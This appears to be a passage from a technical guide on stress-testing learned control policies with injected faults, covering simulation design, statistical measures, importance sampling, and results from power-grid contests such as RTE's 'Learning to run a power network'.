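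A sensor fault also has to reach every controller that uses the sensor. In Chervonyi and colleagues' plant, the learned policy sets a target temperature for the water leaving the chiller, and a PID controller adjusts the compressor to reach it. The PID controller is inside the physics simulation, but the Industrial Task Suite freezes sensor readings on their way from the simulation to the policy. A frozen outlet sensor would therefore affect the policy but not the PID controller. If both use the same sensor in the real plant, the simulated fault is milder than the real one.

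The length of the time step also affects how long a simulated incident lasts. With five-minute steps, a two-minute pump outage either disappears or lasts five minutes, depending on how the program rounds. Simulating short outages accurately requires shorter steps.

In the Industrial Task Suite, a breach of a "hard" limit ends the episode at once, to imitate an operator taking the policy out of service. This makes sense in training, but in an incident test it hides whether the policy would have recovered. A policy that would exceed the limit for five minutes and then bring the temperature down looks the same as one that would let the machines overheat all afternoon. The tester can instead log the breach and let the run continue.

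### When several events fall at the same time

When an incident and another event are scheduled for the same time, the order in which the simulator processes them can change how much damage the incident does. Suppose a factory machine breaks down at 10:00, just when a new job is due to start on it. If the simulator processes the start first, the job is stuck in the broken machine, but if it processes the breakdown first, the job is still waiting and the policy can send it elsewhere.

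Hoss and colleagues solve this by giving each event a priority. The simulator handles simultaneous events from the highest priority to the lowest, and breakdowns always come first. Deliveries come before machine starts, so that a job can start at the moment it arrives, and a machine finishes a job before a vehicle picks it up. Because breakdowns come first, a job due to finish at the moment of a breakdown is still on the machine when the machine fails. The reverse order would also be defensible, but the order has to be the same in every run.

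Wang and colleagues also use a fixed rule for ties. Their simulator keeps a queue of events in time order. It takes the earliest event, moves the clock forward, updates the factory, adds any new events that result, and repeats this until a decision is needed. Several events can occur between decisions, so a machine may break down and a delivery may arrive before the scheduler next acts.

Ties are more common in simulators with fixed time steps, because all events within the same five minutes count as simultaneous. In the cooling plant, a sensor might freeze in the same step in which the pump trips. If the program freezes the sensor first, the sensor keeps showing the temperature from before the trip. If it updates the plant first, the frozen reading already reflects the trip and gives the policy a clue that it happened. The tester also needs a rule for two incidents with the same target,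 such as a pump that loses half its flow and then trips. The simplest rule is to apply only the more severe incident until it ends.

### Why editing a recording is not enough

Adding a fault to the recorded data of a normal run leaves out the policy's reaction to the fault. The method is quick, though, and one recording can be used for many faults.

Suppose the chiller's outlet sensor sticks at 7 °C at noon. In an edited recording, the readings stay at 7 °C from noon onwards, but the commands are still the ones the policy gave in response to the true readings, so the water stays cold. In a live run, the policy receives a reading of 7 °C all afternoon, so it doesn't turn up the chiller when demand rises and the water warms up. The machines then overheat, which the edited recording doesn't show.

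Mittag and colleagues use both methods in their benchmark, which tests a policy trained to land a small simulated spacecraft. They edit recordings to simulate five faults, including noisy, missing and delayed readings. They inject another four during live runs, including an engine control that sticks and a slow drift in how the craft responds. In their view, editing is accurate when the fault can be represented as a change to the recorded observations, and live injection is necessary when the fault changes how the policy and its surroundings interact.

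This division suits their purpose of comparing fault detectors, but it allows editing for too many faults when the test is of a controller. A controller acts on its sensor readings, so even a noisy sensor changes what happens next. An edited recording is accurate only if the fault affects a copy of the data that the controller does not use, such as the feed to a monitoring screen.

The detectors' scores also differed between the two groups. Mittag and colleagues used a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of faulty from normal operation. The best detector scored at least 0.997 on four of the five edited faults and 0.697 on the fifth, delayed readings. For the four live faults, the best scores ranged from 0.636 to 0.927. Editing may not explain the difference, because the groups contain different kinds of fault and delayed readings were hard to detect even in edited recordings.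 Still, a high score on edited recordings is not a good reason to expect a high score in a live run.

Live injection makes comparison harder. Mittag and colleagues run each live fault alongside a fault-free run with the same random seed, and the two runs diverge once the fault begins. At minute 500, they share the time of day but not the state of the plant. People testing a controller usually want this divergence, because it includes everything that followed from the fault. Tracing how it arose requires logging both the policy's commands and the actions the plant carried out. Mittag and colleagues record the two separately, so a stuck control shows up as a mismatch between them.

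### Checking that the incident happened

A log line reading "pump trip injected" shows only that the injector sent an instruction. The duty pump may already have been off, or another part of the program may have overwritten the change before the next step. Counting such a run as a pump trip that the policy survived inflates the policy's record.

Tian and colleagues' tool, which is for robots that handle objects, distinguishes between requesting a fault and the fault occurring. For each type of fault, the program collects evidence that the fault occurred, such as the position of an object after the program moved it, or the requested, issued and observed commands to a robot's gripper. If the evidence is missing, the run counts as an invalid test, not as a success for the policy. For a pump trip, the evidence would be that the true flow through the duty pump dropped to zero at the specified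 time and stayed there until the repair.

They also check whether each fault exposed the robot to the intended hazard. In 1,600 runs with injected faults, every fault took effect, but only 1,230 runs (76.9%) reached the hazard. In the other 370, the robot failed at its task in some ordinary way. For example, a change to how the robot hands over an object doesn't expose it to the hazard if it never reaches the handover. The share of runs that reached the hazard ranged from 51.5% for faults in the gripper command to 100% for faults in handover timing.

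The same can happen in the cooling plant. If a sensor freezes at 7 °C while the water stays at 7 °C, its reading is still correct, so the fault doesn't test the policy. Suppose a frozen sensor matters in 76.9% of runs, and the policy fails in 30% of those. The failure rate over all runs is then about 23%. The 23% measures how often the policy fails when a sensor freezes, while the 30% measures how often it fails when the frozen sensor misleads it.

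Tian and colleagues also ran 1,600 controls in which the injector ran but changed nothing, and their program reported no safety violations due to a fault. The same check takes little effort in a plant simulator. If an incident of zero severity changes the score, the injector is disturbing the simulation in a way the tester did not intend.

### Replaying the run up to the incident

The runs with and without the incident should be identical until the incident starts. Using the same random seed is often enough, but if the policy or the simulator has randomness that the seed does not control, the runs may differ earlier.

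Zhang and colleagues, who also work with robot arms, avoid this by replaying the policy's actions. They first let the policy carry out the task undisturbed and record its actions. Then they restore the starting state, replay the recorded actions up to the trigger, change the scene once and let the policy take over again. Their program checks that the actions before the change were the same in both runs and that only the intended change occurred. Runs that never reach the trigger still count in the results, so a policy cannot improve its score by failing early.

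They tested 14 policies on the same 8,000 pairs of runs. The change lowered the success rate of every policy, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The best policy's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, a net loss of 13.4 points, or 1,072 runs. It succeeded only without the change in 1,336 pairs, and only with the change in 264.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the change matters by shifting the camera either before the robot's first move or during the task. One policy succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the camera in its usual place, 1.3% with the camera shifted from the start and 12.4% with the shift during the task, evidently because it had made useful progress before the view changed. For a cooling plant the order could be reversed, because a pump that trips at full load may do more harm than one that is already out of service when the day begins. Starting an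 episode with the fault already present therefore can't replace a test in which the fault occurs during the run.

In a plant simulator, a faster way to get identical histories is to save the state just before the incident and start both runs from there. At ten seconds per step, this avoids 36 minutes of replay for an incident that starts at 6 p.m. The saved state has to be complete. In the factory simulator of Wang and colleagues, the internal state includes the queue of pending events, the remaining time on each job and the state of the random number generator. The saved state must also include the policy's memory, if it has one, and the sum of past errors in any PID controller that accumulates them.

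Comparing two controllers is harder, because they will have brought the plant into different states by the time the pump trips. The tester can let each controller run the whole day, or let one of them run the plant until the trip and then start both from the same saved state. The second method measures only how well they react to the trip. It misses the benefit of preparation, since a controller that would have kept a tank of cold water in reserve may have to start with a warm one. To decide which controller to install, the tester should run each for the whole day.

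### Common mistakes

A common error is to draw the incident once, when the program reads the configuration, instead of at the start of each episode. If the draw gives minute 410, the pump trips at minute 410 in every run, so a hundred episodes test only one incident. The effect is worse in training, because a policy that can observe the time of day may just learn to prepare for minute 410.

Chervonyi and colleagues say that their simulator gets a newly sampled configuration for every episode. But the shortened code in their paper stores one noise value for each starting condition when the program creates the environment, and adds that same value at every restart. Anyone who copied the code exactly would therefore get the same starting conditions in every episode.

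A simple test catches this error and several others. The tester runs the program's incident-drawing code for 10,000 episodes without simulating the plant. With the pump's trip rate of once per 2,000 hours, about 119 of the episodes should contain a trip, and a correct program will produce between 98 and 141 such episodes about 95% of the time. The start times should be spread evenly over the day. If the program fails to clear old incidents between episodes, the test will usually reveal that too, because too many pumps will already be out of service when episodes start.

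Another error is to reveal the incident through the observations. The obvious case is a variable such as "pump_failed" accidentally included in the policy's inputs. A less obvious case can arise in the Industrial Task Suite, which normally adds the plant's configuration to the observations, because some of its scenarios change that configuration during the run. Users can filter the configuration out, and in an incident test they should at least check whether the policy's copy changes along with the plant. Artificial values can also reveal a fault. Mittag and colleagues imitate a lost reading by setting it to exactly zero, a value that some of their readings rarely take in normal operation. If a real sensor would keep its last value, a policy that learns to look for zeros has learned an artifact of the simulator.

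Paired runs, one with the incident and one without, help find leaks of advance information. The policy's observations should be identical in both runs until the incident starts. If they differ at minute 300 but the pump doesn't trip until minute 410, the policy is getting information about the trip before it happens.

Random draws can also produce physically impossible situations, such as a trip of a pump that is already off, or a valve stuck open and shut at once. The policy may then fail a test on a situation that could never occur in a real plant. *PyProD* (Wu, Kalathil and colleagues, 2021), a simulator for testing the devices that disconnect faulty parts of a local power network, draws a fault's type, place, time and electrical properties at random from ranges set by the user. It first scans the network for places where a fault can occur. If a grounded neutral wire does not run throughout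 the network, the program leaves out faults that involve only one of the three phases (the separate live conductors).

Such checks can prevent many wasted runs. When Tian and colleagues drew robot faults at random with few restrictions, 416 of 600 attempts gave a valid test. Drawing only from permitted settings raised that number to 539. Their own more elaborate method, which is also designed to cover many different kinds of fault, gave 515.

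The checks should apply to the plant's physical state rather than to its instrument readings. A flow of 50 kilograms per second through a stopped pump with no other source of pressure is impossible, but a broken flow meter can easily show it, and a policy may have to deal with that kind of contradiction. The checks should also come before the policy runs. Zhang and colleagues screened their cases for problems such as objects without support or out of reach, and replaced the faulty ones before they had seen any policy's results. Checking only the failures afterwards would inflate the policy's score, because it would remove the impossible cases that the policy failed and keep those it happened to pass.

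A case may pass these checks and still have no solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks do not show that the robot can still complete the task after every change, and their human review of the cases was still incomplete. In a plant simulator, the tester can use the ideal controller from the previous section to check whether a case has a solution.

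## How should the results be measured, and how many runs are needed?

Each simulated run produces a log of temperatures, commands and breached limits. The tester has to reduce thousands of these logs to a few numbers. One number is not enough, because a policy can have a good average despite a few disastrous runs, or recover quickly from deep dips but slowly from shallow ones. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. Showing that fewer than one day in a thousand ends in failure takes about 3,000 simulated days without a failure if pumps trip at their natural rate. The tester needs far fewer days if they make pumps trip more often and correct the failure estimate for the higher trip rate.

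### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score given an incident | Average over the runs in which the incident occurs | Whether the loss is spread evenly or comes from a few disasters |
| Probability of breaching a limit | Share of runs that leave the permitted range at least once | How far and for how long |
| Mean of the worst 5% | Average over the lowest-scoring 5% of runs | What went wrong in them, and how the other 95% went |
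| Depth of the dip | Largest gap between the run and its incident-free twin | How long the dip lasts |
| Recovery time | Time from the incident until performance is back in an agreed band and stays there | How deep the dip was |
| Relative loss | Baseline controller's score minus the policy's, in the same incident | Whether either score is acceptable |

A policy that loses 10 points in every pump trip has the same mean score across those trips as one that loses 100 points in one trip out of ten and nothing in the other nine. A median can be even less informative. Bloor and colleagues' software reports a policy's median return and the typical distance from it, and neither figure would change much if the policy failed on one trip day in ten.

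For limits, Bloor and colleagues use the chance that a run breaks any of them at any time:

P(breach) = 1 − P(every limit respected at every step)

The share of days with a breach can be much larger than the share of time spent in breach. If the water is too warm in 0.1% of five-minute steps, about a quarter of days contain a breach when those steps are scattered at random, but only one day in a thousand does when they fill whole days.

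The mean of the worst 5% of days can reverse a ranking based on overall averages. In the earlier example, controller A scored 100 on normal days and 0 on the 1.2% of days with a trip, while controller B always scored 98. A's worst 5% of days include all its trip days and some normal ones, and average 76. B's average 98, so B ranks higher on this measure.

Controllers can also rank differently on depth and recovery time. After a pump trip, one controller might let the water get 8°C over the limit but correct it within 10 minutes, while another never exceeds the limit by more than 1°C but takes three hours to get back within it. The second is better if the product spoils at 5°C over the limit, but the first may be better if damage builds up with time. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) describes one way to combine the two measures,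 which is to divide the area under the actual performance curve by the area under the curve expected without a disruption. *RESMETRIC* (2025) points out that this kind of measure does not require deciding when a disruption began and ended. The same is true of the total time spent below a threshold.

A power-grid experiment shows how far such measures can diverge. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos corrupted the readings that a learned controller received from a small simulated grid, using random errors at five rates and two kinds of deliberate attack. The most harmful condition, an attack trained by reinforcement learning, cut both the total reward and the time until blackout to less than 30% of their undisturbed values. Yet of the seven conditions, it produced the fewest dips per 1,000 steps, and those dips took the least time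 to reach their lowest point. Judged by dips alone, the worst condition would have ranked among the mildest. One possible reason is that a blackout cuts a dip short.

Tjhay and colleagues measured recovery time from the lowest point to the highest point that followed, so even a run that gets only halfway back to normal has a recovery time. It is safer to decide beforehand what level counts as recovery and report the share of runs that reach it within, say, one hour. Leaving out the runs that never recover would make policies that fail more often look faster.

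Runs also have to continue long enough after the incident. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one algorithm on a standard exercise, driving an underpowered car up a hill, with three limits on episode length. The shorter limits made the average look better and the results look more consistent, because they capped how badly the worst episodes could score.

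### Why paired runs reduce noise

Hot days are hard for every controller. If the learned policy happens to get more of them than the baseline, it will look worse than it is. Running both controllers on the same days, with the same weather, demand and incidents, removes most of this luck from the comparison. For *n* pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

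where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two controllers' scores and ρ is the correlation between them. With separate days, ρ is zero.

Suppose both standard deviations are 4 points and ρ is 0.9. With 100 runs of each controller, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.35 points if the runs are paired and ±1.1 if they are not. Paired runs would usually detect a true difference of one point, which unpaired runs would usually miss. Matching the paired precision without pairing would take ten times as many runs.

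*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated economy where a learned government policy sets taxes, with or without a basic income. Across 22 random seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for this change. An unpaired analysis of the same runs gave −0.097 to 0.018, so even the direction of the change was uncertain.

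The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the two controllers' results, and a negative correlation makes the estimate worse. The scores of two cooling controllers on a hot day will probably correlate well, but their failures may not, because a policy and a PID controller can fail on different days. Pairing also doesn't help estimate how often a single policy fails.

Programmers can lose the pairing by accident if the learner and the plant share one stream of random numbers. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, setting up the larger of two neural networks uses more random numbers, so the two runs start from different states.

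### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure probability is below about 3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. The simulator of Chervonyi and colleagues takes 48 minutes to simulate one day, so 2,995 one-day runs would take about 100 days on a single machine.

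A stricter standard requires more runs. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a tool that calculates how many times to repeat a test of a program with random behaviour. For a 98% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, the tool calculates that 390 runs are needed. For a 99.9% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, just under 7,000 are needed.

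These figures assume that no run fails. With one failure in *n* runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The rule no longer applies if a tester dismisses a failure as a fluke and restarts the count from zero.

The 2,995 days are also an inefficient way to test for pump trips, because only about 36 of them contain one. The rest mainly show that the policy can handle normal days. If the tester already knows that the policy never fails on normal days, simulating 36 trip days without a failure gives practically the same bound. Those 36 runs put the chance of failure on a trip day below about 8%, and only 1.2% of days are trip days, so the overall chance of failure per day is below 0.001.

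### Splitting the total by number of incidents

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the failure probability of a day:

P(failure) = Σ P(k trips) × P(failure given k trips), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first factor comes from the event rate and the second from the test. At one trip per 2,000 hours, the probability of exactly one trip in a day is 0.0119, and the probability of exactly two is 0.00007.

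If 10% of one-trip days end in failure, these days contribute 0.0119 × 0.1, or about 0.0012 failures per day, which is one failure in roughly 2.3 years. Two-trip days would raise this total by only 3%, even if half of them ended in failure. Days without a trip could matter far more because there are so many of them. A failure rate of 0.12% on those days would double the total, so a test that simulates only days with trips can miss half of the failures.

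The formula also shows where more runs would help. Simulating 900 one-trip days is enough to estimate the 10% figure with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Reaching the same precision with days drawn at the natural rate would take about 84,000 runs.

### Making trips more frequent and correcting for it

Simulating one-trip days separately is easy with one type of incident, but twenty types that can overlap create too many combinations. Importance sampling is more flexible. The tester raises the event rates, runs the simulation, and weights each run to correct for how much more or less likely the raised rates made it.

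Suppose the tester raises the pump's trip rate fiftyfold, to one per 40 hours. The expected number of trips per day goes from 0.012 to 0.6, and 45% of days now contain at least one. A run with *k* trips gets the weight

W = (0.02)^k × exp(0.588)

The factor 0.02 (1/50) applies once per trip because the raised rate made each trip fifty times as likely. The second factor, e^0.588 or about 1.80, corrects for the time without trips, which the raised rate made less likely. The exponent 0.588 is 0.6 − 0.012.

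| Trips in the day | Probability at the natural rate | Probability at the raised rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9881 | 0.5488 | 1.800 |
| 1 | 0.0119 | 0.3293 | 0.0360 |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 0.0988 | 0.00072 |

Multiplying the last two columns should give back the natural probability. For one trip, 0.3293 × 0.0360 = 0.0119, as it should.

To estimate the failure probability, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the number of all runs. Of 1,000 days at the raised rate, about 329 have exactly one trip. If 10% of those fail, there are 33 failures, each with a weight of 0.0360, and the estimate is 33 × 0.0360 / 1,000, which is 0.0012 again. Without the weights, the estimate would have been 0.033. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, that speeding up events can produce misleading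 probabilities in this way.

About 2,900 weighted runs give the same precision as 84,000 plain ones. Such savings matter more as failures get rarer. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot's control policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 2,800 runs on average to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred.

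The weight formula assumes that the trip rate is constant, whatever the state of the plant. If the rate rises with load or wear, the tester has to add up the natural rate over the whole run. If this total is Λ, the weight for a fiftyfold increase is (0.02)^k × exp(49Λ). For a pump at its normal rate all day, Λ is 0.012 and the formula is the same as before. For a pump that runs above 90% load all day and trips once per 500 hours, Λ is 0.048 and the second factor is 10.5 instead of 1.8. The constant-rate formula would therefore give failures on heavily loaded days far too little weight.

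### How large weights spoil the estimate

In the pump example, one failure on a day without trips counts as much as fifty failures on one-trip days. If the policy has a rare weakness on days without trips, the estimate will jump whenever such a failure occurs. Raising the trip rate has made this part of the estimate less reliable, because only 55% of the runs are now free of trips.

Long runs can make the method useless. Suppose the tester simulates 30 days at a time and again raises the rate fiftyfold. The average run then contains 18 trips, but 95% of real months contain at most one. Only about one simulated run in 3.5 million would have so few, and its weight would be in the hundreds of thousands or more. Nearly all runs would have weights close to zero. The failure probability estimated from a thousand runs would therefore almost certainly be near zero, even for a policy that fails at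 every trip.

Averaging the weights of all runs, failed or not, reveals this problem, because the average should be about 1. It will be in the one-day example, but in the 30-day example it will almost certainly be far below 1. Shorter runs or a smaller increase in the rate solve the problem. Drawing every tenth run at the natural rate and calculating the weights for the mixture also helps, because no weight can then exceed 10.

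More elaborate versions raise each breakdown rate only when a breakdown would make system failure more likely. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*, applied one to a simulated pool for spent nuclear fuel, using software from the French electricity company EDF. The pool has 15 cooling and power components, including backups, and it fails if too much water boils away within 3,600 hours. The pool has no learned controller, but the statistical problem is the same. In theory, if a breakdown at a given moment would make system failure ten times as likely, the simulation should make that breakdown ten times as frequent. Nobody knows these ratios beforehand, so the researchers approximated them by counting how many of the system's backup paths were already damaged, and refined the approximation as they collected more runs.

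Ten million plain runs gave an estimated failure probability of 1.77 in 100,000 (95% interval 1.51 to 2.03). The best weighted method gave an estimate of 2.19 in 100,000 (interval 1.78 to 2.60) with only 1,000 runs. When the researchers repeated the 1,000-run test 50 times, most of the intervals were narrower than the one from ten million plain runs.

The intervals were not always reliable, though. With 10,000 runs, the best method gave 1.96 to 2.03 and another version gave 1.10 to 1.90. These do not overlap, so at least one missed the true value. On a simpler system of five parallel components, 1,000 weighted runs gave 3.76 to 5.94 in 100,000, while ten million plain runs gave 6.22 to 7.24. Chennetier and colleagues explain that poorly chosen rates in the early rounds tend to produce weights that are too small, which also makes the spread look smaller than it is. This is dangerous in a safety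 test because it makes the system seem safer than it is. A weighted estimate is therefore worth comparing with plain runs on a version of the problem where failures are common enough to count.

### Three sources of spread

A policy's score varies for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The training seed determines which policy the algorithm produces, and the event draw determines which incidents that policy meets. Simulator noise, such as errors in the sensor readings, accounts for the rest. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of learning programs in randomly generated mazes and rooms, separates three similar sources and notes that each needs a different remedy: more training runs, more test maps or more repeats. One common summary of its results was mostly evaluation noise.

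Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points between trained policies, 8 between event draws and 3 from noise. A tester trains five policies and runs each through the same 200 event draws. If the three sources simply add up, the variance of the overall average is

5²/5 + 8²/200 + 3²/1,000 = 5 + 0.32 + 0.009

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only five policies, although results vary more between event draws than between policies. Doubling the number of event draws reduces the standard error only from 2.31 to 2.27, while training five more policies reduces it to 1.68.

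Which sources matter depends on the question. An engineer who is about to install one particular policy can ignore the training seed, because that policy already exists. The engineer needs many event draws. A researcher who claims that one algorithm produces more robust policies than another needs many training runs, and a thousand test days with one policy cannot replace them. The 3/n rule applies here too. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), when none of 50 training runs reached a certain stage of the task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new one would still went up to 7.1%. (This is higher than 3/50 because the interval is two-sided.)

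Many studies use far fewer training runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each algorithm 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two training runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three scores happened to be close.

Small differences between algorithms take many more runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two algorithms at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 × (σ/Δ)² training runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on training language models, reports a measured σ of about 5 percentage points. At that σ, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

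A small number of runs can easily miss rare bad policies. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of the training runs of DQN, a well-known algorithm, did very badly on a simple navigation task. Ten training runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the algorithm looks better and more consistent than it is. Dropping the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging, a popular way to reduce noise, would hide these failures even in a large sample. Patterson and colleagues also recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that covers a chosen share, such as 90%, of the policies an algorithm produces. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a tolerance interval does not shrink towards zero width as runs are added, so it gives a better idea of how bad the next policy might be.

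### Reporting only the best stretch

Suppose a policy fails on 10% of trip days, and the tester simulates 100 trip days in ten blocks of ten. Each block has a 35% chance of containing no failures, and the chance that at least one block contains none is 99%. A report that shows only "the best ten consecutive incidents" will therefore almost always show a perfect record.

The same bias arises when researchers report the best of many versions of a policy saved during training, or the best of many settings. Patterson and colleagues point out that even if a hundred settings are equally good, the highest of their measured averages will be too high, and testing more settings raises it further. Scores can also vary widely between saved versions. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the scores of typical DQN policies had standard deviations of 5 to 21 points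 even across the last 20 saved versions, depending on the task and the variant.

Choosing the best version is fine as long as its reported score comes from new runs. A tester can pick the policy using one set of randomly drawn events, then leave it unchanged and report every run on a second set. Vemula and Gajula's battery policy was the best of ten, so its 96.3% coverage is probably partly due to luck.

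### Why a single robustness score depends on the weights

A single robustness score is an average over types of incident, so someone has to decide how much weight each type gets. Suppose a learned policy scores 95 on pump trips and 70 on frozen sensors, while a PID controller scores 85 on both. If the two types have equal weight, the PID controller averages 85 and the policy 82.5. The policy has the higher average only if pump trips get more than 60% of the weight. At 70%, for example, it averages 87.5.

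Weighting each incident type by how often it occurs at a plant is the obvious way to predict that plant's losses. But these frequencies differ between plants, and a rare type may need more weight if it can wreck a chiller. Reporting the score and number of runs separately for each type lets readers apply their own weights.

Importance sampling lets testers reweight the runs they have already simulated to estimate the failure probability at other event rates, as Chennetier and colleagues note. Suppose another plant's pump trips once per 1,000 hours instead of once per 2,000. The weight of a run with *k* trips becomes (0.04)^k × exp(0.576), and the 33 failures from the thousand accelerated days give a failure probability of 0.0023 per day, or one failure in about 14 months.

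## What have such tests found in simulated power grids, factories and chemical plants?

Power grids have the longest public record of tests with injected failures, which changed the results considerably. One learned controller's score fell from 58 to 19 when a program cut power lines during the run. In simulated workshops with random machine breakdowns, a learned scheduler finished 1–3% sooner than simple scheduling rules did on average, but usually only about as soon as the best rule. On a simulated distillation column, a language model beat a conventional controller at reaching new targets but did about ten times worse when the feed changed.

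### An opponent that cuts power lines

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE began a series of contests called "Learning to run a power network". Entrants write a program, usually called an agent, that controls a simulated high-voltage grid in five-minute steps. If a line stays overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends in a blackout as soon as any customer loses power.

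The agent's cheapest option is to change how lines, power stations and customers connect to each other inside a substation. This costs almost nothing, and there are tens of thousands of ways to do it. The agent can also switch whole lines off and on or, at a higher cost, tell power stations to change their output.

In 2020 the organisers added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines while the agent is running the grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes that year's contest. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one line from a list of ten and kept it out of service for four hours.

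*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a report on the 2021 contest, lists the organisers' three aims for the opponent. It should not be so aggressive that the contest becomes an unrealistic game and puts people off entering. It should be unpredictable, so that agents cannot learn its patterns. It should also be equally aggressive towards all entrants.

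For 2021, the organisers made the attacks less regular. The time between attacks followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about one day, so each five-minute step had roughly a 1 in 288 chance of an attack. At that rate, more than a third of days have no attack and about a quarter have two or more. Attacks lasted between two and eight hours. Heavily loaded lines were more likely to be attacked, but the organisers limited the most attacked line to four times as many attacks as the least attacked one. The opponent still cut only one line at a time, so the contest did not test simultaneous failures.

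Weighting the targets by load makes the test more realistic but slightly less equal. The attacks came at the same times and lasted equally long for all entrants, but did not necessarily hit the same lines, because an agent's decisions affect how much power each line carries. An agent that spreads the load well may therefore face easier attacks.

The attacks are also much more frequent than real failures. With one attack a day spread across ten lines, each line fails about every ten days, so a contest score does not measure how often a real grid would black out.

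### Scores with and without the opponent

In the 2020 "robustness track", each agent had to run a grid of 36 substations through 24 one-week scenarios it had not seen before. An immediate blackout scored −100, lasting as long as an agent that does nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. The remaining 20 points were for reducing operating costs, but no agent earned any of them.

A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu won with an average score of 59.26, and Huawei came second with 46.89. An agent that used no machine learning came fifth with 41.38 by trying out a short list of substation changes in simulation. The learned agents also simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one, so the contest did not test what a neural network would do on its own.

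Marot and colleagues also compared scores with and without the opponent, using an earlier 2020 contest that differed only in having none.

| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (1st in the robustness track) | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei (2nd) | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China (3rd) | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Learned agent from the earlier contest | 58.21 | 19.10 |
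| Simple rule that only reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The State Grid agent had the highest score without the opponent but the lowest of the three prize-winners with it. The agent from the earlier contest, the only one of the four learned agents trained without the opponent, lost two-thirds of its score. An agent that does nothing scores zero in both columns but blacks out sooner when lines are failing, so the two scales are not quite the same. This does not affect the ranking within each column.

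Every agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. After studying these weeks, the organisers judged that four were hard but feasible with substation changes alone and that three would also have required changes in power station output. The other two looked nearly impossible with the tools the agents had, so failing them is weak evidence against an agent.

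The winning agent, from Baidu, had both its best performance and a surprising failure in one December week. At six in the morning, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one region. Over the next four hours the Baidu agent took 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five, and kept the grid running while every other agent failed. Marot and colleagues considered some of these sequences too complex for a human operator to work out. A later attack caused a blackout under the same agent, though they thought a human could most probably have handled it.

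### Learned agents against better rules

The winner's lead may not be due to learning, since the agents also differed in their hand-written rules and in the actions they could choose from. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) made a closer comparison, starting from Huawei's entry. The rule-based version of that entry simulates 208 substation changes and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. Its average score was 38.44 across 30 runs of the 24 test weeks, each with a different random seed.

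They then improved the rules by adding 300 substation changes chosen to keep the grid stable even if another line failed, which raised the average score to 41.88. Returning the substations to their original layout whenever the grid was calm raised it further, to 48.90. A learned agent with the same list of actions and the same rule for calm periods scored 49.12. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85), but the learned agent made its decisions faster. This comparison did not include Baidu's agent, which used a different training method and could also change power station output.

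Across the 30 seeds, the same agent's score on the same 24 weeks had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a single contest score depends partly on luck. Second and fifth place in the 2020 track were only 5.5 points apart, and their order could easily have been different with another seed. Using the same attack times for everyone would remove some of this luck but not all. Baidu's 12-point lead is much harder to explain by luck.

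In the 2021 contest, the two best agents each finished 16 of the 24 weeks. With about seven attacks a week, an agent with a 94% chance of surviving each attack would do about as well, finishing 65% of weeks (0.94^7 ≈ 0.65). If a line failed only once a month, a grid run by such an agent would black out about once every year and a half. This is a rough guide at best, because the failures were concentrated in a few difficult weeks. Each agent failed eight weeks, and seven of those were the same for both.

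That contest also gave agents points for warning a human operator. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The best agent gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four. In many of the other failures, the agent raised the alarm just after an attack on a high-voltage line, too late for a person to take over.

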